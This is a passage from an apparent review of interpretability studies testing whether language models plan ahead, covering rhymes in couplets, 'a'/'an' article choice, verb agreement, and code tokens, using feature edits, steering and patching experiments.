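The newline's states differed measurably between the two poems, and the patch had a small effect on how the new line began. With the patch, 33 lines began with the word that ended line 3 of the other poem, compared with 4 without it. So the newline in this model contains information about the rhyme word, but that information has little or no effect on the rhyme.

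Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected a patch that redirected 1.4% of lines, or about 18. Without a patch, the model produced the original rhyme in 28% of lines. If the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, the patch might have redirected about 28% of lines, or roughly 350. The result therefore excludes a large effect of the newline in Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder that missed the relevant features can't explain the result, because the patch replaced the entire state.

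The 1.4% figure treats the lines as independent, but they come from only seven pairings, so the true limit is probably higher. The model could also attend to the last word of line 3, which the patch left unchanged. If it normally uses both positions but gives the last word priority when they conflict, the newline would seem to have no effect. The test also doesn't rule out a plan that forms at the last word or during line 4.

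Jacopin's control runs also didn't include a patch at the last word of line 3, which would have shown how far patching any single position can redirect the rhyme in this model. In Ma and Rui's experiments, patches at the last word redirected 37% of lines in Gemma-3-1B and 78% in Gemma-3-4B, while patches at the newline redirected 1% and 0%. Gemma 2 2B probably behaves similarly, but that is inferred from a different generation of models.

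The minimal-pair test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of this form, too few to reveal a change. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku or Gemma-3-27B, and Jacopin presents it as a failure to recover the original finding at small scale, not a refutation. Gemma 2 9B would be a natural model to patch next, since it is in the same family and steering at its newline does change the rhyme.

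## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

If a model stores a rhyme but uses it only at the end of the line, editing that rhyme doesn't change the earlier words. To test whether a represented target also shapes the words before it, researchers can start with a case with a single intermediate token. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article must be "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper".

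### What correct prediction already requires

Let $c$ be the prompt. The probability that the next token is "an" is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with "an":

$$P(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_{w} P(\text{an},\, w \mid c)$$

where $w$ runs over every word that could come after the article. Here are some invented numbers for the example:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
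| "an accountant" | 0.50 |
| "an auditor" | 0.05 |
| "a bookkeeper" | 0.30 |
| "a clerk" | 0.10 |
| "a certified accountant" | 0.05 |

"An" therefore has a probability of 0.55 and "a" has 0.45. Each value is the sum of the probabilities of the nouns that take that article, so if a model predicts these values correctly, its article probabilities depend on which nouns are likely to follow. Good next-token prediction can produce this dependence without a goal.

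Suppose researchers remove "accountant" from the model's candidates. The remaining continuations have a total probability of 0.45, of which "an auditor" accounts for 0.05. If the model chooses the article using a forecast of the noun, the probability of "an" falls to 0.11 and the model switches to "a". A model that had planned to write "accountant" would also switch to "a" if the edit removed its plan. Even after an edit, then, the article alone can't distinguish a plan from a forecast that the model uses.

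A plan and a predictive summary could lead to different articles if the most likely noun took "an" but several less likely nouns together made "a" more probable. A model committed to the most likely noun would write "an", while a model forecasting the article would favour "a". Training works against this kind of commitment because it would make the model worse at predicting the article. This case is also rare in the experiments, which mostly use descriptions that fit one noun.

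An intervention can establish how the model arrives at the article. The model could have learned that descriptions of financial work often lead to "an", without representing any noun. Or it could represent "accountant" first and use that to choose the article. Editing the noun's representation should change the article only in the second case.

### Which models choose "an"

Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts of this kind for 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to generate the descriptions, then removed or rewrote the vague ones. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without one the models didn't follow the pattern and produced something other than an article.

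Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article, which is how often the model chose that article when the noun required it. Every Qwen3 model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Among the larger models, recall for "an" rose steadily with size and passed 0.8 at 14 billion parameters.

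Small models might choose the wrong article because they can't produce the intended noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article themselves and looked at the next word. Given the correct article, the larger models produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and even the smaller ones often did. So an inability to produce the noun explains only part of the small models' failure.

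Hanna and Ameisen also supplied the wrong article. The best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases, producing phrases like "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may have a planning goal strong enough to override the grammar. But a model could also work out the noun again from the description after reading the article, and give grammar too little weight. The test would also count a more skilful response as a failure, since a model that kept "accountant" as its target could write "a certified accountant".

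### Removing and strengthening the noun

To edit the noun, Hanna and Ameisen first needed to find the transcoder features that represent it. They selected features active on the last word of the prompt, "is", that met at least one of two conditions:

- the feature makes the intended noun, or the beginning of it, more likely
- the noun appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly

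Neither condition mentions the article. If editing these features changes "an" to "a", the selection hasn't guaranteed that result.

They then zeroed the noun features when a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. In prompts that needed "an", zeroing made the correct article less likely, and boosting made it much more likely. The fivefold boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which had moderate recall without the edits.

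As a control, zeroing the same number of random features at the same position occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't help. It is therefore unlikely that just any strong disturbance would push a model towards "an".

In prompts that needed "a", neither edit to the noun features had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the models' bias toward "a", the more common article in English. Because a model writes "a" by default, it will still do so without its representation of "therapist", but it needs its representation of "accountant" to write "an" instead. Their attribution graphs are consistent with this explanation. When a model correctly chose "an", more of the influence on its output passed through the noun features than when it failed, but for "a" the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

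A correct "a" is almost no evidence that the model used the coming noun. The causal evidence comes from the 105 nouns that take "an". In the zeroing experiment, it comes only from those that a model got right.

The same features help explain the effect of model size. On prompts that needed "an", the two smallest models had few noun features active. The 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they didn't, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models seem to fail partly because they don't activate the noun features strongly enough before the article, which would explain why the boost helps them.

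### Whether the noun feature raises "an" by itself

These edits could work in a simpler way. Since "accountant" so often follows "an", the vector that its feature adds to the residual stream might also raise the score of "an". Other features could raise the scores of both articles because an article fits there, and the noun's vector would then make "an" score higher than "a". The model would have no separate step that uses the noun to choose the article.

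Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating both edits while freezing the model's other features at their original values. The noun features could then affect the output directly, but not by activating later features. Zeroing the noun features now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of their influence must therefore pass through later features. This fits the attribution graphs, in which "accountant" activates features that promote "an".

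This shows that the choice takes more than one step, but a forecaster could take the same steps. To calculate the sum over nouns, a network might well represent the likely nouns first and then use them to raise the probability of "a" or "an".

Hanna and Ameisen also strengthened noun features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as more evidence that a noun feature doesn't directly make the article more likely. The result also suggests that a noun feature influences the article only when the context already calls for one. The measure is strict, though, since "the accountant" would be grammatical but still count as lacking "a" or "an".

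### The objection that "an accountant" is one unit

A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then be no more of a plan than writing the first half of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection themselves and answer it with a task where they consider it much less plausible that the model stores the two words as one item. The model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1", whereas a larger remainder would need "are".

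They generated 360 such problems from the numbers 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. All the models did well when the answer called for "are". When it called for "is", the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters were perfect. Zeroing or boosting the features for the number again affected only the rarer form, "is". The direct-effects test again gave weaker results than the full edits, but the gap was smaller than for the articles.

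These results are harder to interpret than those for "an". Features for the number 1 were more common than features for other numbers, and the models made mistakes only when the answer was 1. The edits may therefore have failed on "are" because there was less to edit, because the models already favoured "are", or both.

The task clearly separates arithmetic from preparation. Whether given "is" or "are", the small models almost always supplied the correct number, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but either did it too late to choose the verb or didn't use the result.

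When Hanna and Ameisen forced Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to use the wrong verb, accuracy on the number fell sharply, and after a wrong "is" these models tended to answer "1". The verb and the number can apparently influence each other. Qwen3-8B chose the right verb without intervention and largely kept the right number when given the wrong verb. Hanna and Ameisen infer that the larger models are more sensitive to agreement.

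The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because "there is one" is still a common phrase. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) answers the objection more directly by studying invented words. It examines how models choose between forms, such as "a" and "an", that depend on a neighbouring sound. In three small models, Kim and Lee found a direction in the token embeddings (the model's initial encodings of tokens) that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted the direction only to words whose spelling agrees with their sound, but it still classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including "hour" and "university".

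They then made 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of ordinary words overall but weren't close to any particular word. They assigned each one to a reserved token, put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", and asked for an English translation. As they moved the embedding along the sound direction, the model's preference shifted from "a" to "an". No model had seen these new words with an article, so none could have stored "an" with the new word as a unit. However, the noun is already in the Chinese sentence, so the model has to prepare for a word it was given rather than one it chose.

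Kim and Lee also tested ordinary text, where the noun hasn't appeared yet. They trained a linear map from the state that produces the article to the state that produces the next word. In late layers, the map's five most likely words included the actual next word about 90% of the time, although they kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the next word. They used the map to convert the sound direction into a direction in the earlier state, then edited that state along it. In the best layers, this switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases. The rate was 86% in Llama-3.3-70B, 75% for French "le" or "la" versus "l'", and 66% for Italian "un" versus "uno".

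Those rates are high, but they don't clearly show that the forecast noun causes the article. The edit is made late in the network, just before the model produces the article, when the state probably already encodes that choice. Since an article strongly indicates the next word's first sound, the map could have learned to read that sound from the article itself. The edit would then simply overwrite the model's choice of article. In Llama-3.3-70B, the edit works only in the final layers, after the next word has become readable, which both explanations predict. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they infer the mechanism through an added probe and haven't identified the exact computation.

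### Spanish gender and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen had much less success with Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", a description of an octopus, should continue with "el pulpo". Across 411 nouns, recall of the feminine "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and editing noun features had little effect. Few noun features were active, and those responded to the English word. "Octopus" has no gender in English, so a feature for it doesn't by itself indicate "el". Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 models aren't very capable in Spanish, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model fluent in Spanish would prepare the article.

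Chinese, which these models handle well, puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as English does in "three head of cattle". The researchers wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then weakened the features for one sentence's noun and strengthened those for another's. This is a more specific test than zeroing features, because the edit has to produce a particular new word. The model switched to the other noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

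Blocking indirect effects reduced the rate by about half. Much of the influence here may therefore be direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are also too few to establish how widely the effect holds.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used questions to test how all 23 of their models choose between "a" and "an". They paired ten nouns that take "an" with ten that take "a", such as "eye" with "heart" and "elephant" with "whale". They steered each pair in both directions, so they count the ten pairs as 20. They calculated a steering vector for each noun from 13 questions that strongly suggested it, and tested the vector on five more. They also wrote seven neutral questions for each pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

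Every prompt began with two solved examples, whose answers were "a bicycle" and "an airplane". The researchers tried steering at the last word of the question, the question mark and the newline after it, and kept the most effective combination of position and layer. The last word was usually the best position, though in the Llama and Qwen models the question mark worked best for neutral questions.

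In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common in the answers, and steering towards a noun that takes "an" had the opposite effect. The target noun also became more common. Steering worked quite well with neutral questions, but when a question strongly suggested the other noun, the target appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions that called for it. Maar and colleagues suggest that the model spreads information about the answer over several positions, so an edit at one position changes only part of it.

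The experiment covers far more models than Hanna and Ameisen's, but it shows less about how a model arrives at the article. A vector that separates questions about eyes from questions about hearts contains everything that differs between them, including any early preference for "an" or "a", so it could change the article directly rather than by changing the planned noun. Steering at the last word may also amount to asking a different question, much as an edit at the rhyme cue amounts to changing the prompt. Maar and colleagues also count articles and nouns separately, so their totals don't show whether both changed in the same answers.

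They tried to distinguish the two routes in a smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B. A typical question is how many keys remain if there were seven and four were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". The model could choose "are" without representing the number of remaining keys, which they call improvisation, or it could represent that number and use it for both the verb and the answer, which they call planning.

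| Correct answer | Direction of steering | Verb changes | Number changes to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Towards 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | Towards 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

In the second row, the verb often changes but the target number never appears, which looks more like improvisation. The evidence for planning comes from the first row, and mostly from a few prompts. For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Each answer has only ten test questions, so one prompt like that could account for almost all of the 9.4% average.

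Maar and colleagues also added "is" to the prompt without steering, to check whether the verb alone would lead the model to write "1". It never did, so the changed verb alone doesn't explain the cases where steering produced "1". They call this suggestive evidence of planning. The steering vector could still carry separate information about the verb and the number, since it comes from questions that differ in both. The result also varies by model, because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B tend to answer "1" after a forced "is".

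## Whether the words in between change to fit the new target

A model has only the article in which to prepare for "accountant". In a couplet it has most of a line. When researchers edit a represented rhyme and the model then writes a different line, they may have found any of three things:

1. The intermediate tokens changed.
2. They changed more than they would between two random samples from the unedited model.
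3. The new tokens suit the new target better than the old ones did.

An edit reveals backward planning only if the words in between change to fit the new target. A changed line may mean nothing, because a model that samples its words seldom writes the same line twice. A change larger than sampling would produce shows that the edit influences the words, but the words can change without leading toward any particular ending.

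The best-known evidence comes from the carrot couplet, which Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which Maar and colleagues quote as evidence of backward planning. The new line no longer compares the hunger to a starving animal, and "a powerful" fits "habit".

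However, almost any fluent line suits its own last word. An improvising model might write "His hunger was a powerful" and only then select "habit" because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits the words already there. To distinguish this from planning, researchers have to compare the words before the ending in edited and unedited lines, over many couplets. Maar and colleagues describe Lindsey and colleagues' evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model, and they designed their own tests to supply the counts it lacked.

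### A new opening and the same rhyme

Jacopin found very large changes in the intermediate tokens, but the changes had nothing to do with the rhyme. He gave small open models the first three lines of a poem, applied a suppress-and-inject edit at the newline, and let them write the whole fourth line. In one setting, he used Gemma 2 2B with a transcoder of 426,000 features, suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", and injected "around".

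With the edit, 703 of the 720 lines began with "Around", and none did without it. The edit controlled the next word but had lost its influence by the time the model reached the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. A researcher who counted changed intermediate tokens would still record a success almost every time.

Llama 3.2 1B behaved the same way, with the injected word opening 470 of 540 lines. With a larger transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened about half of the lines, and in Qwen3-0.6B the edit had almost no effect. Across the four settings, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines after the full edit and came first in 1,540 of them.

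Jacopin's preregistered measure was the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme family. In the "around" setting, this number rose from 21 to 38 ($p = 0.03$). The measure would also count a line that merely repeats "around" at the end, so he recounted under stricter rules.

| What counts as a redirected line | Lines without the edit | Lines with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The last word is in the same rhyme family as "around" | 21 | 38 |
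| The same, but the last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| The same as the first row, but "around" does not occur before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| The same as the first row, but "around" does not occur anywhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Excluding only the lines that end on "around" removes the statistical evidence for an increase ($p = 0.42$). Under the rules in the last two rows, the edit seems to make the injected rhyme rarer. The unedited model sometimes used that rhyme, as in "Her father was nowhere to be found", probably because "about" and "around" share a vowel.

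Jacopin concludes that the edit removes redirected rhymes that the model would otherwise produce. The recount doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because 703 of the 720 edited lines contain "around" and the last rule disqualifies all of them. Only 17 edited lines remain, and at the unedited rate we would expect fewer than one to end in "found" or a similar word. The recount does show that the apparent success came largely from the injected word. He presents the recount as exploratory because he chose the stricter rules after seeing the results.

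In the other three settings, the design could have detected redirected rhymes in 1.3% to 5% of lines, but the rates didn't differ from those without the edit. This agrees with his patching experiment at the same position. He injected features that make a particular word more likely to come next, which explains why they acted immediately.

### Removing a target in poems and in code

One way to strengthen the requirement is to ask that the old target disappear along with the old words. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in this way and apply the definition to both poetry and computer programs. They use features from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's MLPs. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$, and a later token in its output is $y_m$. A feature $f$ counts as a planning feature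 for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

- Future-token encoding: $y_m$ is among the vocabulary items that the feature's output direction, $W_\ell[f]$, raises most.
- Precursor influence: subtracting $\alpha W_\ell[f]$ from the residual stream at an earlier position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes $y_m$ but has an effect only immediately before the model writes $y_m$. They label a case "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt or the edit produces nonsense.

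Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so the researchers look for the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next token. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 feature-position pairs. They group the pairs that point to the same later token and edit each group together.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both criteria at any point in the line. When they examined the features behind "habit" by hand, they found some for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" itself had a causal effect only at the last word. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised, which fits Jacopin's results on the base version. Their search could have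 missed a plan in the part of the prediction that the chosen features didn't recover.

They did find planning in the same model when it wrote short Python programs. They took 60 tasks that it solved correctly from a standard collection of basic programming problems, MBPP. Three of their examples are:

| Task | Later token | What the model writes when researchers subtract the features for it |
|---|---|---|
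| Sort pairs by their second element | "1", in the sorting key | A closing bracket in place of the comma before the key |
| Calculate a tetrahedral number | "2", in the factor $n+2$ | A recursive calculation in place of the correct formula |
| Form the largest number from some digits | "sort" | A line beginning "max_num =" in place of "digits" |

All three edited programs fail their tests. In the sorting task, the sorting key can't follow without the comma, so the comma plays the same role as "an" before "accountant". The features for "sort" are also active just before the model writes "digits", so the edit there changes a word that leads directly to the target.

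The tetrahedral example is weaker. The earliest relevant feature is in the lowest layer, on the word "find" in the problem statement. Subtracting that feature may change how the model reads the task, much as an edit at the rhyme cue changes what the line has to rhyme with.

Precursor influence also doesn't require the intermediate words to fit a target, because any edit that sends a program down a different path may remove a token that belonged to the old one. The researchers remove a target without supplying another, so they can't check whether the new words prepare for a new target. Their criteria distinguish an early influence on the text from a last-moment choice, but finding out whether the intermediate tokens suited the target requires inspecting each example.

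Nainani and colleagues also found that the base model solved the improvisation cases consistently but did worse on those that involved planning. They infer that instruction tuning refines an existing ability. Maar and colleagues likewise report that instruction-tuned models get higher planning scores on couplets.

### More change than sampling produces

Hanna and Ameisen compared the effect of steering with that of random sampling in Qwen3 models. They counted how many opening tokens the steered second line shared with the one the model wrote when it always chose the most probable token. They then did the same for second lines sampled at random from the unsteered model.

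In the 0.6-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, steering changed the opening no more than sampling did. In the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed it more than sampling did, even when the steered model also took the most probable token at each step. Steering therefore influences the intermediate tokens in the larger models.

The count stops at the first difference, so replacing "And" with "The" counts the same as rewriting the whole line. An edit can also change the opening for reasons unrelated to the rhyme, as with "around".

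Maar and colleagues avoid random variation by keeping the text fixed. They run an existing couplet through the model with and without the steering vector, then compare the two sets of next-token probabilities at each position in the second line. One measure is how often the most probable token differs. Another is how often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, exceeds 1:

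$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities without steering and $Q$ those with it. The divergence is zero if the two agree.

In one couplet, steering Gemma3 27B from rhymes in "-ee" towards rhymes in "-ight" changed the most probable word after "Now", the first word of the second line, from "it" to "all". The divergence was still below 1 at that point, but both measures showed a change at a comma later in the line. Steering can therefore affect word choice almost from the start of a line.

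Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally had more positions where the probabilities diverged. Model size had much less effect on how early they first diverged. The base versions of Gemma2 had unusually high divergences that the other measures didn't match, so the threshold of 1 may not mean the same thing in every model.

### Guessing the rhyme from the rest of the line

Maar and colleagues use their regeneration test to find out whether the new words suit the new rhyme. They remove the first line, so the model has no rhyme to match and must supply the last word from the rest of the second line alone. For example, one unsteered second line, which follows a first line about a brick house, reads "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every" with an "-ick" word unusually often, the words before the rhyme must make that rhyme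 more likely.

Some rhyme families come up often anyway because their words are common. Maar and colleagues therefore estimate a chance level for each model from how often lines end in families they were not written to rhyme with. For example, if lines written for other rhymes end in a given family 3% of the time on average, a 3% rate for lines written for that family would be no evidence of planning.

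Regeneration rates were above chance in all 23 models. The rates for steered lines, scored on the new rhyme family, were close to those for unsteered lines, scored on the original family. In Gemma3 27B, this also held for individual rhyme families. So a line the model wrote while steered towards "-ight" suggests an "-ight" ending about as strongly as a line it wrote after a first line that ended in "-ight".

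This is the most direct evidence that the words in between change to fit the new target. A model that ignored the rhyme until the last word would fail the test, because its earlier words would suit one rhyme family no better than another. However, a model with a forecast that influences each word would also pass, as the "rabbit" and "habit" example showed.

A shared subject can also look like preparation in this test. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" tend to be about light and darkness, and so do the lines that follow them. A second line about stars suggests an "-ight" word even if the model wrote it without planning the rhyme. The chance level comes from lines on other subjects, so it doesn't correct for this effect.

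Steered lines follow a first line written for a different rhyme, so that line's subject is less likely to explain why their words fit the new target. But the steering vector is an average over lines that end in "-ight" words, so it keeps what those lines share, which could include some of their subject matter. Shared subject matter would be a less likely explanation if steering also worked for rhyme families such as "-ip", whose words have less in common.

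Another limitation is that Maar and colleagues delete only one word. They steered Gemma2 9B to write "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" alone makes "light" a likely ending. A model could pass the test by choosing its rhyme a word or two before the end. Regeneration therefore shows that some of the line fits the rhyme, but not how early the model began fitting the line to it.

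### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues traced part of the route by which steering changes intermediate tokens. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the newline in layer 27 and looked for places around the middle of the second line where the next-token probabilities had shifted strongly. Head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31, which attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, appeared to be important.

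To measure their contribution, the researchers ran the model without the steering vector but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. Let $d$ be the score of the first word of the steered continuation minus the score of the first word of the unsteered one. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

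| Where the two lines part | Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | Effect recovered by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | 89% |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "in vain" | "quite sick" | 59% |
| "Soaring above" | "where true joy will sing" | "bathed in golden light" | 93% |
| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "day and the night" | "ages they sing" | 66% |

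In the first row, the unsteered model scores "every" 2.6 higher than "sun", and the fully steered model scores "sun" 5.48 higher than "every". With only the two heads changed, "sun" scores 4.61 higher. Recovering a large share of the effect doesn't always change the model's choice. In the last row, the two heads recover 66% of the effect, but "day" still scores higher by about 1.

The scores are for words that come before the rhyme, such as "every" or "sun", so the steered information about the rhyme affects which intermediate tokens the model chooses. Most of this information passes through two attention heads, and MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn it into specific predictions. Patching these MLPs recovers nearly all of the effect.

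The heads usually make a significant difference only near the end of the second line. "Bathed" comes three words before "light", and "quite" comes immediately before "sick". Maar and colleagues chose these four examples because steering had a strong effect in them, so the results show that the model can use this route but not how often it matters. The researchers leave open whether other models rely on so few heads.

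In the attention-blocking experiment on Gemma3 27B, regeneration scores were highest when neither the last word of the first line nor the newline was blocked. Both positions seem to contribute to the wording of the next line as well as to its ending.

### The old line serves the new rhyme equally well

Hanna and Ameisen tested fit differently and reached the opposite conclusion. For each couplet, they took the original second line and one that the model wrote while they steered it towards another rhyme, and removed the last word from both. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme.

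If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. The rates were about equal. In the notation used earlier for the total effect of an edit $e$ on a target $t$, they found that

$$\sum_c P(c)\, P(t \mid c, e) \;\approx\; \sum_c P(c \mid e)\, P(t \mid c, e)$$

The left side uses the intermediate tokens $c$ that the model wrote without steering, and the right side uses those it wrote under steering. Steering changed these words, but the new words did little to help the new rhyme. Almost all of the effect on the ending remained when the model had to continue from the words it wrote without steering.

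The researchers also had the model finish both lines without steering. The original rhyme appeared nearly 100% of the time after the original line and about 60% of the time after the steered one. This difference is only weak evidence that the original words suited the original rhyme better, because the rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. The researchers had kept only couplets that rhymed successfully, and an unsteered model that takes the most probable token after its own line will normally write the same last word again.

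A 60% rate of the original rhyme is also high for lines steered toward a different one. The first line was still present to set up the original rhyme, and the steered words evidently did little to prevent it.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models show no strong backward planning in couplets, but add that results for the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models trend in that direction. Given the steered line, these models were somewhat better at reaching the new rhyme and somewhat worse at reaching the old one.

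This agrees with the circuit they describe, in which the model retrieves the rhyme sound from earlier text about halfway through the line. It could hardly choose words before that point to fit a rhyme it hadn't yet retrieved. It could choose the last few words to fit, although in most of the couplets they examined, the relevant features represented a sound rather than a particular word.

### Preparing a short phrase

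In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had found features for specific words, such as "night". They suspected that models use these features to plan for a short phrase rather than a whole line. To test this, they used the features to steer models in ordinary prose, where no rhyme was needed.

They gave each model 100 fragments of sentences, each 5 to 15 tokens long, from a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. While the model continued a fragment, they multiplied the features for one word by 3, 5 or 7. A result counted as full success if it met three conditions:

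- The model wrote the chosen word.
- The text was coherent up to that point.
- The preceding words had changed to suit the chosen word.

A program checked for the word, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged coherence. Its judgments agreed with the researchers' in 80% of 100 examples. The researchers found it unreliable at judging whether the preceding words had adapted, so they assessed that themselves in a sample for each model.

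In some of the successes, the new words clearly suit the target. One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but strengthening "night" changed this to "She saw a cat in the night". Strengthening "dream" produced phrases such as "American dream" and "a recurring dream", and "recurring" suits very few other nouns.

Larger models wrote the chosen word more often and adapted the preceding words to it more often, but their text wasn't more coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of examples met all three conditions. The results also depended on the strength of the edit, because too strong an edit made the model write the word where it didn't belong.

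Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features may work by making familiar phrases that end in the target more likely, though they describe their uncertainty as rather high. This resembles the objection that "an accountant" is a single unit. If the model has stored "in the night" as a phrase, promoting "night" may promote the whole phrase, with no separate step to work out the words before it. Because the researchers activated the features themselves, the test also shows only what the features can do in prose, not how often the model uses them in a couplet.

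### Why the couplet studies disagree

Maar and colleagues report that steered lines lead up to the new rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen report that they barely do. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues tested 23 models, including Qwen3 models, and regeneration beat chance in all of them. Model differences may still explain part of it. The attention-head evidence comes from Gemma2 9B, and Qwen3 may adapt only the end of a line, while Gemma adapts more of it.

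The position of the edit matters most for comparisons with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues edited candidate words that were available at the newline, before the second line began. Ma and Rui found that in Qwen3 models the rhyme depends instead on the last word of the first line. An edit there changes a sound that the model may not retrieve until later, so a negative result in Qwen3 doesn't contradict Haiku's "powerful habit" line. But position explains little of the disagreement over Qwen3 itself, since both studies edited the end of the first line.

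Maar and colleagues also used a different type of edit, an average-difference vector, which changed the rhyme more reliably than Hanna and Ameisen's edits to individual features. The vector could also change more of the information the model uses to choose its words. It could shift the subject more too, which would raise regeneration scores even if the model did no backward planning.

The two tests also measure different quantities. In regeneration, neither the first line nor the edit is present when the model produces the last word, so only the intermediate tokens can make the target more likely. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the edit still steers the model towards the target, which may hide a modest contribution from the intermediate tokens.

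A hypothetical example shows how large this difference could be. Suppose an edit affects only 40% of couplets. Without the edit, the target has a probability of 0.05 after the original words and 0.20 after words that have changed to fit it. In the affected couplets, the edit multiplies the odds of the target by 100, which raises these probabilities to 0.84 and 0.96.

| What the model sees when it supplies the last word | Average probability of the target after original lines | After steered lines |
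|---|---|---|
| The second line alone | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Both lines, with steering still on | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The same lines more than double the target's probability in one test and raise it by about a tenth in the other. A researcher could reasonably report backward planning from the upper row and little or none from the lower one. Both studies' measurements could therefore be right if the words in between adapt in some couplets but the edit can produce the rhyme without that adaptation.

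To settle the question, researchers would have to apply both tests to the same lines from the same models, for instance Qwen3-14B and Gemma3 27B. Using the average-difference edit in both would reduce the number of couplets in which steering fails. They would also need comparison lines on the same subjects as the steered ones but written for another rhyme. If the advantage in regeneration disappeared against those lines, subject would explain it.

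Researchers could then cut the steered line off at successive points and have the model complete each fragment without the first line or the edit. If the new rhyme becomes more likely only when the fragment includes the last two or three words before it, the model prepares a short phrase, which is close to what Hanna and Ameisen suspect. If the rhyme becomes more likely after only the first few words, the model begins preparing much earlier than their account of Qwen3 allows.

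## Whether the target holds when the context is disturbed

Researchers can test whether a represented target is a plan or a forecast by making the model continue from words it would rarely write, without changing the target representation. The two accounts predict different endings for the line when those words suit another target.

Suppose a model is given the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and usually ends the second line with "night", but sometimes with "light". Researchers then force the second line to begin "The lantern's glow". These words suggest "light", though "The lantern's glow gave way to night" would still be a good line. If the model is only forecasting the last word, its forecast should shift towards "light". If it has planned "night", that word should stay almost as likely as before, and the model's next words should lead towards it.

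Researchers should also try changes that are irrelevant to the ending, such as replacing "quite" with "so". Under either account, the ending should stay the same. If it changes anyway, the model's choice is sensitive to irrelevant wording, and a shift after "The lantern's glow" would be weak evidence.

### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for the size of the shift. Let $A$ be "night", $B$ be "light" and $f$ be the forced tokens. In terms of odds,

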